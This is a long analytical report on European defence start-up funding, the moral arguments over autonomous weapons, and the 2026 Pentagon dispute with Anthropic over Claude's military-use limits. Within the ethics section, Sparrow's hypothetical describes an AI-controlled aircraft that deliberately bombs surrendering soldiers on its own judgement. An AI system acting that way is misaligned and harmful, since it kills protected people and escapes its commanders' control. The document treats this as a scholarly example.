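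The forecast looks reasonable. To meet it, start-ups would have to raise about $30 million a day for the rest of the year, compared with $28 million a day up to then. Dealroom's previous forecast was also close. Olson (2025), in *To Fight Drone Wars, EU Needs Tech-Style Finance*, quoted a projected rise of 132% for 2025, which would have taken start-up funding from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion, slightly above the final figure.

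Rounds of $100 million or more supplied over 85% of the European money. Helsing and Quantum Systems, another Munich drone maker, raised $3 billion between them in July, or 40% of the total. Nexithon Technologies' *Europe’s $10.5B defence tech boom and the exit gap underneath it* (2026) instead says that seven rounds of over $1 billion each supplied 85% of the money across all NATO and allied countries, which is very unlikely. Start-ups in NATO countries had raised $27.1 billion, so the seven rounds would have to total about $23 billion. Anduril, Helsing, Shield AI and Quantum Systems account for $9.5 billion of that, and the Finnish satellite company ICEYE for at most $1.2 billion. The last two companies, Saronic and the missile maker Castelion, would have had to raise over $12 billion between them.

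In Dealroom's breakdown by product, drones raised $4.7 billion, Earth observation satellites $1.8 billion, counter-drone systems and rocket launchers $1.2 billion each, uncrewed boats and other maritime robots $796 million, and ground robots $77.6 million. These sums add up to almost $9.8 billion, well over the $7.4 billion total, so Dealroom must count some companies more than once. The ranking is probably still right, and the gap between drones and ground robots is too wide for double counting to explain.

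NATO Innovation Fund's *European Defence, Security & Resilience Startups Smash Record* (2026) puts 2025 funding for defence, security and resilience startups at $8.7 billion. That is more than three times Dealroom's $2.6 billion for defence alone, although Dealroom supplied the data for both. Roughly 70% of the larger sum went to companies outside the narrower defence count. According to the same announcement, AI "underpinned" 44% of the funding. That share seems to count everything an AI company raises, including what it spends on factories, so it can't be read as the share spent on AI.

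### Has defence taken money from civil start-ups?

Defence took 11.1% of European venture capital in 2026, according to Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026). Nexithon Technologies puts the 2025 share at 4%.

Those shares allow a rough test of crowding out. If $7.4 billion was 11.1% of the total, European start-ups had raised about $67 billion by late September, of which $59 billion went to companies outside defence. The 2025 figures imply that civil start-ups raised about $62 billion in that whole year, so they raised almost as much in less than nine months of 2026. Olson gives the 2025 defence share as 6.2%, which would mean civil start-ups raised only about $39 billion that year and would make their growth in 2026 look even faster.

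Civil funding might have grown even faster without the weapons boom, and the test can't show whether it would have. It does rule out the idea that investors simply moved their money out of civil technology and into drones.

Munich has 4.1% of Europe's venture-backed defence start-ups but received 40% of their 2026 funding, so hiring there could plausibly raise local engineers' wages. Nexithon Technologies reports that the region's carmakers have been letting go the kind of skilled workers that defence companies need. As long as that continues, a drone maker can hire people who have just lost civil jobs, and the loss to civil industry is smaller than Goolsbee's American wage data would suggest. That loss would grow if the carmakers began hiring again or if civil robot makers wanted the same people.

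### American money in a European company

American investors supplied 47% of the venture money for European defence start-ups in 2026, up from 12% in 2020, according to Nexithon Technologies. Investors rarely publish their individual contributions to a funding round, so any such share is an estimate.

Part of the reason is that American funds are better placed to contribute to larger rounds, according to Dealroom's Lorenzo Chiavarini, whose view is reported in OODA Loop's *US funding drives investment for European military tech start ups* (2024). Concerns about whether weapons fit environmental, social and governance standards were also still limiting European investment in 2024. McKim (2026), in *Why American investors love European defense startups*, also points to restrictions on how European firms can invest.

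Helsing (2026) named ten investors in its 2026 funding round. Eight are American, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorganChase, one is Canadian, and one, Plural, is European. Helsing nevertheless says it remains "predominantly European-owned".

Both can be true, because each round sells only a small part of a company. If the valuations in the table include the new money, investors bought about 10% of Helsing in 2026, 5% in 2025, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2023. Suppose Americans had bought every one of those shares, which they did not. The earlier owners would still hold

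0.90 × 0.95 × 0.91 × 0.87 ≈ 68%

of the company. The sum leaves out any earlier American investment and any sale of existing shares, so it supports Helsing's statement without proving it. Ownership also doesn't settle who controls a company, since investors can negotiate board seats or a veto over a sale.

For a European government, control of a defence company matters more than where its money comes from. A ministry that buys European drones to depend less on Washington gains little if American shareholders could move the company or sell it to an American rival. A minority stake without special rights does not give them that power, and they bear part of the loss if the company fails.

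Helsing's investors will eventually want to sell. Nexithon Technologies describes an "exit drought", meaning that owners of defence start-ups have few chances to list them or sell them to a bigger company. However, it also reports 21 exits across NATO and allied countries in 2025, up from an average of eight a year from 2021 to 2024, and Dealroom projects 31 for 2026. The combined value of exits should still fall from $18.6 billion in 2025 to $15.4 billion in 2026, which would cut the average from almost $900 million to about $500 million. Only one of the ten largest defence exits was European, the London encryption company Arqit, worth $1.4 billion when it listed in 2021. Helsing's owners would need an exit about thirteen times that size to sell at its 2026 valuation.

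### Public funds as shareholders

Besides giving grants and placing orders, some European governments now buy shares in weapons companies through public funds.

Twenty-four NATO members back the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund, with more than €1 billion, according to Dealroom and the fund's *Defence, Security and Resilience in Europe* (2026). It invests in "deep tech", young companies whose products rest on new science or engineering. In July 2026 Helsing raised more than the fund's entire capital, so the fund can do little to change the prospects of the largest companies.

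The fund could do much more for small ones. An investment of 5% of its capital, or €50 million, in ground robots would equal almost three-quarters of what European ground-robot start-ups raised in the first nine months of 2026. These machines carry supplies and can help clear mines, so they also have civil customers.

Britain's National Wealth Fund is a state-owned investor that grew out of the country's infrastructure bank. In November 2026 it and the American firm Valor Equity Partners led a $700 million funding round for UFORCE, a Ukrainian company that makes autonomous systems for air, land and sea. Tech.eu's *Ukrainian defencetech UFORCE raises $700M Series A at $6B valuation* (2026) reports that UFORCE will use the money to expand production outside Ukraine. UFORCE describes its products as combat-tested, so the fund was investing in military technology rather than civil technology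 that an army might later adopt.

In the drone factory example, if a state fund buys shares in the company, its money lowers the factory's cost to the other investors, as a grant does. Those investors may also think an order is more likely, because a government that owns part of a company has a reason to want it to succeed. The same interest could put pressure on military officers, who should be free to report that a drone doesn't work. That risk is smaller if the fund and the purchasing officials answer to different ministries.

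The fund will get its money back only if it can eventually sell its stake in UFORCE, to a buyer or on the stock market, for at least what it paid. Taxpayers would share in any gain, which they don't when the state gives a grant, and would bear part of any loss.

Public money still comes mainly through orders. In October Tech.eu reported that Germany was funding tens of thousands of interceptor drones, which shoot down other drones, as Quantum Systems expanded in Ukraine. Investors probably learn more from a commitment on that scale than they would from a small government shareholding.

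### Should investors stay out of weapons?

Technology companies and their backers had long treated defence as disreputable. Olson notes that Google banned the use of its AI for weapons and surveillance tools but has since relaxed the ban. Prima Materia, the investment firm of Spotify's co-founder Daniel Ek, invested in Helsing's 2023 funding round alongside American venture funds.

Helsing's founders defended such investment when they raised money in 2024, writing that the company would help in "giving democratic societies the ability to deter and defend" themselves (Helsing, 2024). They had shares to sell, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. Ukraine has needed enormous numbers of drones, and somebody has to pay for the factories before the orders arrive. An investor who believes that Ukraine was right to defend itself, but refuses on principle to finance any weapons, is relying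 on other people to finance them.

The argument gives weaker support for investing in a particular company. A fund that buys shares in a drone maker finances whatever the company later makes, for any customer, including weapons the investor might reject. DJI's experience shows that a manufacturer has little control over its drones once others resell them. A more careful investor could ask which governments the company will sell to and whether a person must choose each target, and write the answers into the investment agreement.

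Critics worry more that investors who mean to exclude weapons can end up with them in their portfolios through funds labelled "dual-use" or "resilience". Suppose a pension fund that rules out arms makers puts €20 million into a resilience fund, which buys a company whose drones inspect power lines. Two years later an army becomes the company's main customer, and the company adds explosives to the drones. Venture funds usually lock up investors' money for about ten years, so the pension fund can't easily withdraw.

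This can happen even when the label is honest. Much of the $8.7 billion in the broad 2025 count went to companies that Dealroom doesn't class as defence, and refusing all of them would deprive civil firms of money. A promise at the time of purchase is too weak for technology that can change use so quickly. A limit on the share of a company's revenue that comes from weapons, checked every year, would work better, although a company developing its first weapon has no such revenue yet. The pension fund could also negotiate the right to opt out of any investment that breaks its rules.

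Exclusions almost certainly don't slow Helsing's production of weapons. Investors wanted more shares than the company was selling, so if one refused, another would take its place at the same price. European exclusions may mainly have raised American investors' share. A refusal matters more to a ground-robot company that has found only two interested funds.

Investors who exclude weapons may accept all of this and still not want to profit from killing. Their objection holds even if excluding weapons doesn't change the number of drones, so evidence about oversubscribed rounds can't refute it. But savers can act on it only if they have a choice. The Canada Pension Plan's investment board took part in Helsing's 2026 round, and most Canadian workers have to pay into the plan, whatever they think of attack drones.

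## The moral arguments for and against weapons that choose their own targets

Investors who refuse to profit from any weapon don't need an opinion on autonomy. Most people accept that an army may sometimes kill, so for them the dispute is whether software may choose the target. The answer depends partly on what the target is, so each argument is worth testing on two different weapons.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, already chooses its own targets by searching for radar signals and diving into their source. In his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings, listed it among weapons that already had some autonomy.

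The other weapon is hypothetical: a small drone whose software sorts the people it sees into fighters and civilians, and attacks the fighters.

### What the law demands of an attack

International humanitarian law imposes three duties on attackers, whatever weapon they use. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) restates them for armed forces that use AI. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. The law also protects fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

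The radar munition does well on distinction, because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. Proportionality is harder, because the munition can't detect that the enemy has parked the radar beside a school. An officer has to judge proportionality before launch, for the whole search area and for as long as the munition circles. That is manageable for half an hour over open desert, but over a town the judgement goes out of date as people move around.

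The people-hunting drone has trouble with all of these rules. Heyns doubted that robots could tell whether a soldier was wounded or surrendering. Many modern fighters wear no uniform, so software would have to judge from their behaviour whether they are fighting. Heyns gives the example of distinguishing a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in ordinary clothes. AI has improved enormously since 2013, and a large model would probably recognise raised hands in a clear picture. But cheap attack drones run small models on shaky video, often in poor light.

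Proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would decide in the circumstances, and the military value of a target can change within hours. Some philosophers doubt that software could ever make this judgment. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues against their view, which it describes as the claim that nobody can write moral reasoning down as a set of rules. The practical reply is to use such weapons only where there are no civilians, which removes the need to weigh civilian lives.

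States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether each new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result. If a software update adds people to the targets a drone may attack, a review done before the update is of little use.

### Ten fighters among a thousand people

Software that rarely makes mistakes can still pick mostly the wrong people. Suppose 1,000 people live in a village and 10 of them are fighters. The drone's software flags 95% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians:

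- fighters flagged: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- civilians flagged: 0.01 × 990 = 9.9

About 51% of the people the software flags are civilians. Its maker could still truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, because it sorts about 990 of 1,000 people correctly.

The result depends on how many of the people in view are fighters. If p is that share, s the share of fighters flagged and f the share of civilians flagged, then

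civilian share of those flagged = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + sp]

The table applies the same software to four places.

| Setting | Fighters per 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village with one fighter | 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 91% |
| Village with ten fighters | 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| Town that most residents have left | 200 | 190 | 8 | 4% |
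| Front-line trenches | 990 | 940.5 | 0.1 | 0.01% |

Under the Additional Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A flag that is wrong half the time leaves doubt, so attacking everyone flagged in the village would be unlawful. Attacking everyone flagged in the trenches might be lawful until somebody surrendered. The 0.01% figure does not reflect the danger to surrendering soldiers, because it includes them as fighters.

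Better software would help, but its error rate would have to fall a hundredfold. To flag only one civilian for every hundred fighters in the village with ten fighters, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 10,000. A second check would achieve almost the same if its errors were independent of the first check's, since on average only 0.1 civilians would be wrongly flagged both times. But if a pipe on a man's shoulder caused an error in the first check, it would probably cause one in the second.

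A larger share of the radar munition's possible targets are military. Suppose an area holds 10 air-defence radars and 50 civilian ones, on ships and at an airport. With the same error rates, the munition would flag 9.5 military radars and 0.5 civilian ones, so about 5% of its targets would be civilian. Its error rate should also be lower in practice, because radar signals differ from one another more clearly than people do.

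### Would machines behave better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose work the US Army partly funded, makes the best-known case for these weapons. It rests on how badly people behave in war. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 official survey of American soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property when it wasn't necessary. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

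A robot doesn't feel fear or anger, and it doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed. It can also combine information from many sensors. Arkin believes the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 partly because its crew fitted new information to what they already expected.

Arkin argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that if robots eventually obey the law better than soldiers, armies may have a moral duty to use them. But he limits the claim to narrow situations where robots work alongside soldiers, expects progress to be slow, and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

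The survey shows that many soldiers behave badly, but not how often they shoot the wrong person, which is the rate to compare with the drone's 1%. A frightened soldier in the village might do worse than the software, or might hardly ever shoot at a farmer. Without an estimate for soldiers, nobody can say whether the drone would pass Arkin's test.

Holding fire also works better for some machines than others. Heyns accepted that a robot could move closer to a suspect and shoot only if the suspect shot first. This would remove most of the false alarms in the village. A cheap drone that explodes on impact has a short battery life and can attack only once, so its operators have little reason to let it wait.

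Soldiers can also show mercy, and Heyns worried that machines built to meet the legal minimum could never do more than the law requires. *Crimes of Dispassion* adds that systematic killing by such weapons dehumanises the people who use them as well as those they kill. Arkin's partial answer is that remote-controlled weapons already make killing too easy for their operators, and he wants restraint built into the technology.

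A more practical objection is that software good at telling fighters from civilians could advise soldiers instead of replacing them. Soldiers would benefit from the better sensors and still decide whether to fire. Arkin's argument therefore favours full autonomy only where a person can't decide in time or can't reach the weapon.

### Safer troops, jammed links and rival armies

Remote-controlled drones already keep soldiers out of danger. Autonomy would let armies use drones with fewer pilots and in places that no radio signal reaches. The moral worry is that the attacker's soldiers become safer while the other side's civilians bear the risk.

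*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) analyses this with an example developed from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, and a government can reduce that risk in several ways.

| Policy | Risk that people face | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
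| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and halve it for the rest | None for 10 million; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Protecting most people by putting a few at greater risk saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, yet it seems unfair because it leaves a million people worse off. Another policy also spreads risk unequally but leaves nobody worse off, and Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can resemble it. They require that enemy civilians face less risk of unjust death than an all-human army would impose on them, and that this risk be as low as technically feasible.

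The radar munition could easily meet both conditions in a thinly populated area. Whether the people-hunting drone meets the first depends on what soldiers would have done without it. If an infantry assault on the village would have wrongly killed 20 civilians, a drone that kills 10 meets the first condition. It would fail the second if sending each picture to a person for approval were feasible and would have saved most of the 10.

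The most practical argument for autonomy is that an enemy can jam the radio link between pilot and weapon. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, accepted that radio links were a weak point and that some combat would become too fast for people, and expected both to push armies towards full autonomy. But terminal guidance, as used in Ukraine, deals with much of the jamming problem while leaving the choice of target to the pilot. The remaining cases are those in which no pilot can see the target. Radar-seeking munitions are meant for such cases, since an air-defence crew may switch its radar on for only a minute. Armies have less need to kill individual people whom no pilot can see.

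If only one side refuses these weapons, it may lose. Sparrow thought once any country could use weapons without human supervision, all the others would have a powerful incentive to follow. Simpson and Müller respond that most countries gave up anti-personnel landmines in the 1997 Ottawa treaty even though rivals might keep them. But in 2025, more than a quarter of a century later, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave that treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Simpson and Müller also point out that it is easier to give up a weapon before anyone has it, and the trials in Ukraine mean time is running out to do so.

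The rivalry argument is stronger for some weapons than for others. Without munitions that attack radars, a state may be unable to break through an enemy's air defences. It loses much less by refusing to let software hunt for fighters in villages, because copying an enemy's unlawful attacks would do little to protect its own people.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Nearly twenty years after Sparrow's article, *Warfare* (2026), an overview of autonomous weapons, still lists gaps in accountability among the main problems. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow rules out each possible defendant:

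- The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. The more it learns from experience, the less they can predict or control what it does.
- The commanding officer sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. It would be unfair to punish an officer for decisions that were out of the officer's control.
- The machine can't be punished unless it can suffer in a way that people would find morally compelling, and no existing machine comes close.

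Sparrow argues that the least an army owes its enemies is that somebody can be held responsible for their deaths. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the victims or to the officer who takes the blame. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who make real choices but can't bear full responsibility for them.

Simpson and Müller draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison with child soldiers. When the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda sent children to kill, its leader Joseph Kony was responsible, as were the adults who helped him. Giving a dangerous tool to somebody who isn't competent to use it is negligent, and the same applies to giving a weapon to software.

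They then propose dividing responsibility the way it is divided for a bridge. Regulators set how reliable the bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If it falls because an engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, perhaps nobody is. Likewise, some wrongful deaths from a properly tested and used weapon would be tragic but nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller accept this if the weapon meets their two conditions on civilians' risk, and they call for regulation, not a ban.

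The village example shows why such a standard is hard to set. If the standard allows one civilian death for every hundred fighters, the same software passes in the trenches but fails badly in the village. Regulators would have to approve a weapon for particular places, and officers would have to use it only there.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, instead questions Sparrow's claim that the officer lacks control. In Himmelreich's definition, officers control an outcome if they can give an order such that

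1. the outcome would occur if they gave it, in all relevantly similar situations, and
2. the outcome would not occur if they did not.

Suppose an officer sends drones to the village with orders to attack everyone their software flags. The officer can't control which civilians die. But the chance that the software flags at least one of the 990 civilians is 1 − 0.99⁹⁹⁰, or more than 99.99%. Some civilians will almost certainly die if the officer gives the order, and none will die in this attack otherwise, so the officer controls whether any die. In the trenches, with 10 civilians, the chance is about 10%, so the officer controls the risk of a death but not whether one occurs.

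Himmelreich thinks controlling the risk is enough to make the officer at least partly responsible, which could mean having to explain the decision and perhaps apologise. Sparrow could reply that an officer who took a reasonable 10% risk and was unlucky doesn't deserve a prison sentence, so the two may disagree mainly about blame. Himmelreich also considers only control, not what the officer knows. If the manufacturer told the officer that the software wrongly flags one civilian in 10,000 when it is really one in 100, much of the blame should move to the manufacturer.

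Sparrow's argument is strongest against a machine that forms its own aims. He wrote that existing autonomous weapons were like artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. That comparison fits the radar munition, and probably also a drone that hunts people with a fixed classifier. A weapon run by a large AI model that plans its own attack would be closer to the aircraft he imagined.

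The legal gap is harder to close than the moral one. A commander is criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to act, but software doesn't plan crimes in the way this rule assumes. Heyns suggested that armies assign responsibility before each use, record what the weapon does and review the footage of every lethal attack. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone of high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. Victims' relatives would then know who had accepted responsibility, though that person might have done nothing wrong.

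Keeping a person involved doesn't settle who is responsible. Sparrow asked whether a fighter pilot is to blame for trusting a computer that marks an aircraft as hostile. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, raises the same problem for software that only advises commanders, and finds no international agreement on the legal status of using such models in war. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the most pressing danger is that commanders will use machines as an excuse to give up their own judgement. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a post on the Practical Ethics blog, argues that there are no killer robots, "just us". On that view, people are always responsible for a wrongful killing, although identifying them may take an investigation that armies have little reason to carry out.

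### Dignity

Heyns asked whether it would still be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, including enemy fighters, if the software made no mistakes and the law named a responsible officer for every attack. In his view, a human has to make the decision and feel the loss of each life. If he is right, no level of technical performance can justify the weapon. Some critics have compared using such weapons to pest control.

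Kahn (2022) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wrote in 2012 that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". Kahn calls the resulting view Prohibitionism. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* argues that campaigners for a ban should put dignity first. This makes sense, since better software could answer complaints about errors but not the complaint about dignity.

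Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* also bases an argument on the respect that armies owe enemy fighters. A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), argues that autonomous weapons are no different in this way from weapons that people already accept. A gunner who fires shells at a map square, for example, never sees the people there or thinks of them as individuals.

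Simpson and Müller expect the horror to fade as robots become ordinary, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. They add that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect. But people can get used to things that are wrong, so the horror could fade even if it was justified. A better point in their favour is that many villagers would probably choose a 1 in 1,000 risk of death from machines over a 2 in 1,000 risk from soldiers.

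The dignity argument applies only weakly to the radar munition, because no software decides anything about a person. The radar's crew may die, as they would from an artillery shell. The argument applies much more strongly to the people-hunting drone, which kills people because of how they look to a camera. Landmines are worse still by this argument, because they kill whoever steps on them, and Heyns counts the lack of a human decision among the reasons for banning them.

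Defenders of artillery can say that an officer decided to attack the position, and the same is true when an officer sends a drone against one trench for ten minutes. The disagreement is then partly about how large an area and how long a period one human decision can cover before it stops being a decision about the people who die.

### Easier to start, harder to stop

A government that risks only machines has fewer grieving families to answer to. Heyns feared that the public would lose interest, that governments would use force more readily, and that they would use these weapons to kill individuals abroad. He also noted that total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. For example, if autonomous weapons cut deaths per war by 40% but made wars twice as common, total deaths would rise by 20%.

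This weakens the comparison between drones and soldiers. In the infantry example, the drone passed because soldiers would have killed 20 civilians. If the government would never have risked an infantry assault, the alternative was no attack and no deaths. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and don't claim to have answered it.

The argument's supporters also don't always apply it consistently. Body armour and precise missiles make war less risky for the side that has them too, and nobody wants to ban body armour. Heyns replies that lowering soldiers' risk differs from removing it, since a side that risks nothing is no longer really fighting a war. But remote-controlled drones have already removed much of the risk, so software that picks targets would add less to this problem than participants in the debate often imply. Its main effect would be to let an army use more drones, because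 each one would no longer need a pilot.

Cheap weapons also help the defender. A smaller country that can destroy an invading army with machines may never be invaded. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, leaves open whether autonomous weapons would make wars worse or less bad, and nobody has good evidence on this yet.

These weapons could also make a war harder to stop. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists escalation among its strategic concerns, as well as failures that spread at machine speed. If two armies' systems react to each other within seconds, a false alarm could set off an exchange of fire before any officer understands what has happened. The radar munition may be more dangerous here than the people-hunting drone, because destroying air defences is often the first step of a larger attack. An underwater weapon that waits for weeks without a radio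 link could sink a ship after a ceasefire, whereas a drone with half an hour of battery life soon stops by itself.

### What this means for the people who build and fund them

Heyns warned that forecasts about autonomous weapons would steer investment and could come true as a result. In the drone factory example, an investor who hears that autonomy is inevitable is more willing to pay for the factory, and the factory then makes the order more likely.

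Engineers can't leave the moral questions entirely to the army. Arkin, who wants to build these systems, says that scientists and industrialists should answer for violations of the law alongside commanders and soldiers. For Simpson and Müller, engineers are to blame if a weapon falls short of the required reliability. Sparrow is more lenient, holding that a maker who has honestly described the weapon's limits passes the responsibility to whoever uses it. Even then, the maker has to measure those limits, and an error rate from a test range is a poor guide to how the weapon will perform in a village.

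Lawsuits probably won't force makers to do this. Heyns pointed out that many people build such a system, that perhaps none of them fully understands how its parts interact, and that victims would often have to sue abroad without the money to do so. Investors have more power, at least before they invest. They could ask what kinds of target the software accepts, how often it wrongly flags civilians in different settings, and whether the weapon records its attacks.

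What investors should do with the answers depends on which objection persuades them. An investor who accepts the dignity argument should refuse the people-hunting drone even if it never makes a mistake. One who agrees with Simpson and Müller should pay for the testing and back the drone only if the results are good enough. Either could reasonably fund the radar munition unless they think it makes war more likely.

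Radar munitions, like the power-line drones in the pension fund example, can be repurposed. An agreement to fund only radar munitions would therefore have to cover software updates and specify who may change the list of targets. The company can enforce such a limit on an army only if it keeps some control over the software after the sale.

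## Anthropic, the Pentagon and who decides what military AI may do

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, three days to drop two limits on how the military could use it. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. One court has since struck down that label, and another has upheld a second label under a different law. The disputed limits came from Anthropic's contract, but the Pentagon also has its own rule on autonomous weapons, which is looser than many people assume.

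### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first wrote a policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012. The version in force when the Anthropic dispute began, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term. A person need not approve each target, so an officer may exercise enough judgement by deciding where, when and why to launch a munition that then finds its own targets.

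The directive therefore does not ban autonomous weapons. It sends some of them to a senior review, on top of the testing and legal checks that other weapons get. Here is how it would probably treat some of the weapons described earlier:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ship gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor supervises | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects, under supervision |
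| Attack drone with terminal guidance | No | An operator picks the target |
| Jammer that chooses which radios to block | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
| Munition that searches for radars | Probably | It chooses its own target in an attack |
| Drone that hunts for fighters in a village | Yes | It chooses which people to kill |

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the weapon must finish its attacks within the area and time the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop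 or ask an operator. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", but not the legal check.

Outsiders know little about how often these reviews happen, because the Pentagon does not publish a list of the weapons it has reviewed. Congress has asked for yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and for notice within 30 days of any change to the directive. Many of the drones in the Pentagon's bulk orders may never go through review, since terminal guidance is exempt.

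The directive is also an internal policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. This is one reason some AI companies have wanted limits of their own.

### Google and Project Maven

Google was the first large AI company to have a public dispute over military AI. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to pick out vehicles, people and buildings in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied some of the image recognition. When its role became widely known in early 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

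Google said the software only flagged images for a person to review, so it was far from being an autonomous weapon. The employees worried that the same software could later help to choose targets, and Google had no obvious way to prevent that. In June 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms, though it would keep working with the military on other things.

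After Google left Project Maven, other companies took over the work, chiefly the data-analysis firm Palantir, and it grew into a system that American forces use to find and manage targets. In February 2025 Google removed its promise about weapons and surveillance, less than seven years after making it, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies should help them. No customer or regulator could hold Google to the promise, because the company had made it only to itself.

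### What Anthropic sold and what it ruled out

Anthropic limits how its AI may be used through its terms of use, which bind the customer. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out these facts, which neither side disputes, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

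For this work Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its ordinary customers get. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These two prohibitions existed only as written terms, because Anthropic can't see what military users ask Claude and can't alter or switch off a model already running on Pentagon systems.

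In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. Officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract to buy AI.

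Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, an objection that better models could remove. On surveillance, it argued that AI lets a government learn things about Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. If so, a use could be lawful only because Congress had not updated the law, and better models would make the problem worse. The company also had a commercial interest in keeping the limits, since it presents itself as the careful AI developer. It told the court that giving them up "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

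The weapon at issue was probably not a small attack drone, because a model like Claude needs far more computing power than the $50 to $100 guidance modules in Ukrainian drones can provide. Such a model could more plausibly run in a data centre and assign targets to many drones at once.

### The ultimatum and the label

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He might instead obtain Claude without limits by using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to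 meet defence needs.

Lin found it hard to see how the same company could be both a danger to national security and essential to it. A defender of Hegseth could answer that it is dangerous to depend on a supplier you can't direct.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

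Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March. Its reasoning came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had been negotiating with Anthropic. The under secretary is one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. Michael wrote that the company wanted an "operational veto", could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, and had become hostile in the press.

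Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to that use.

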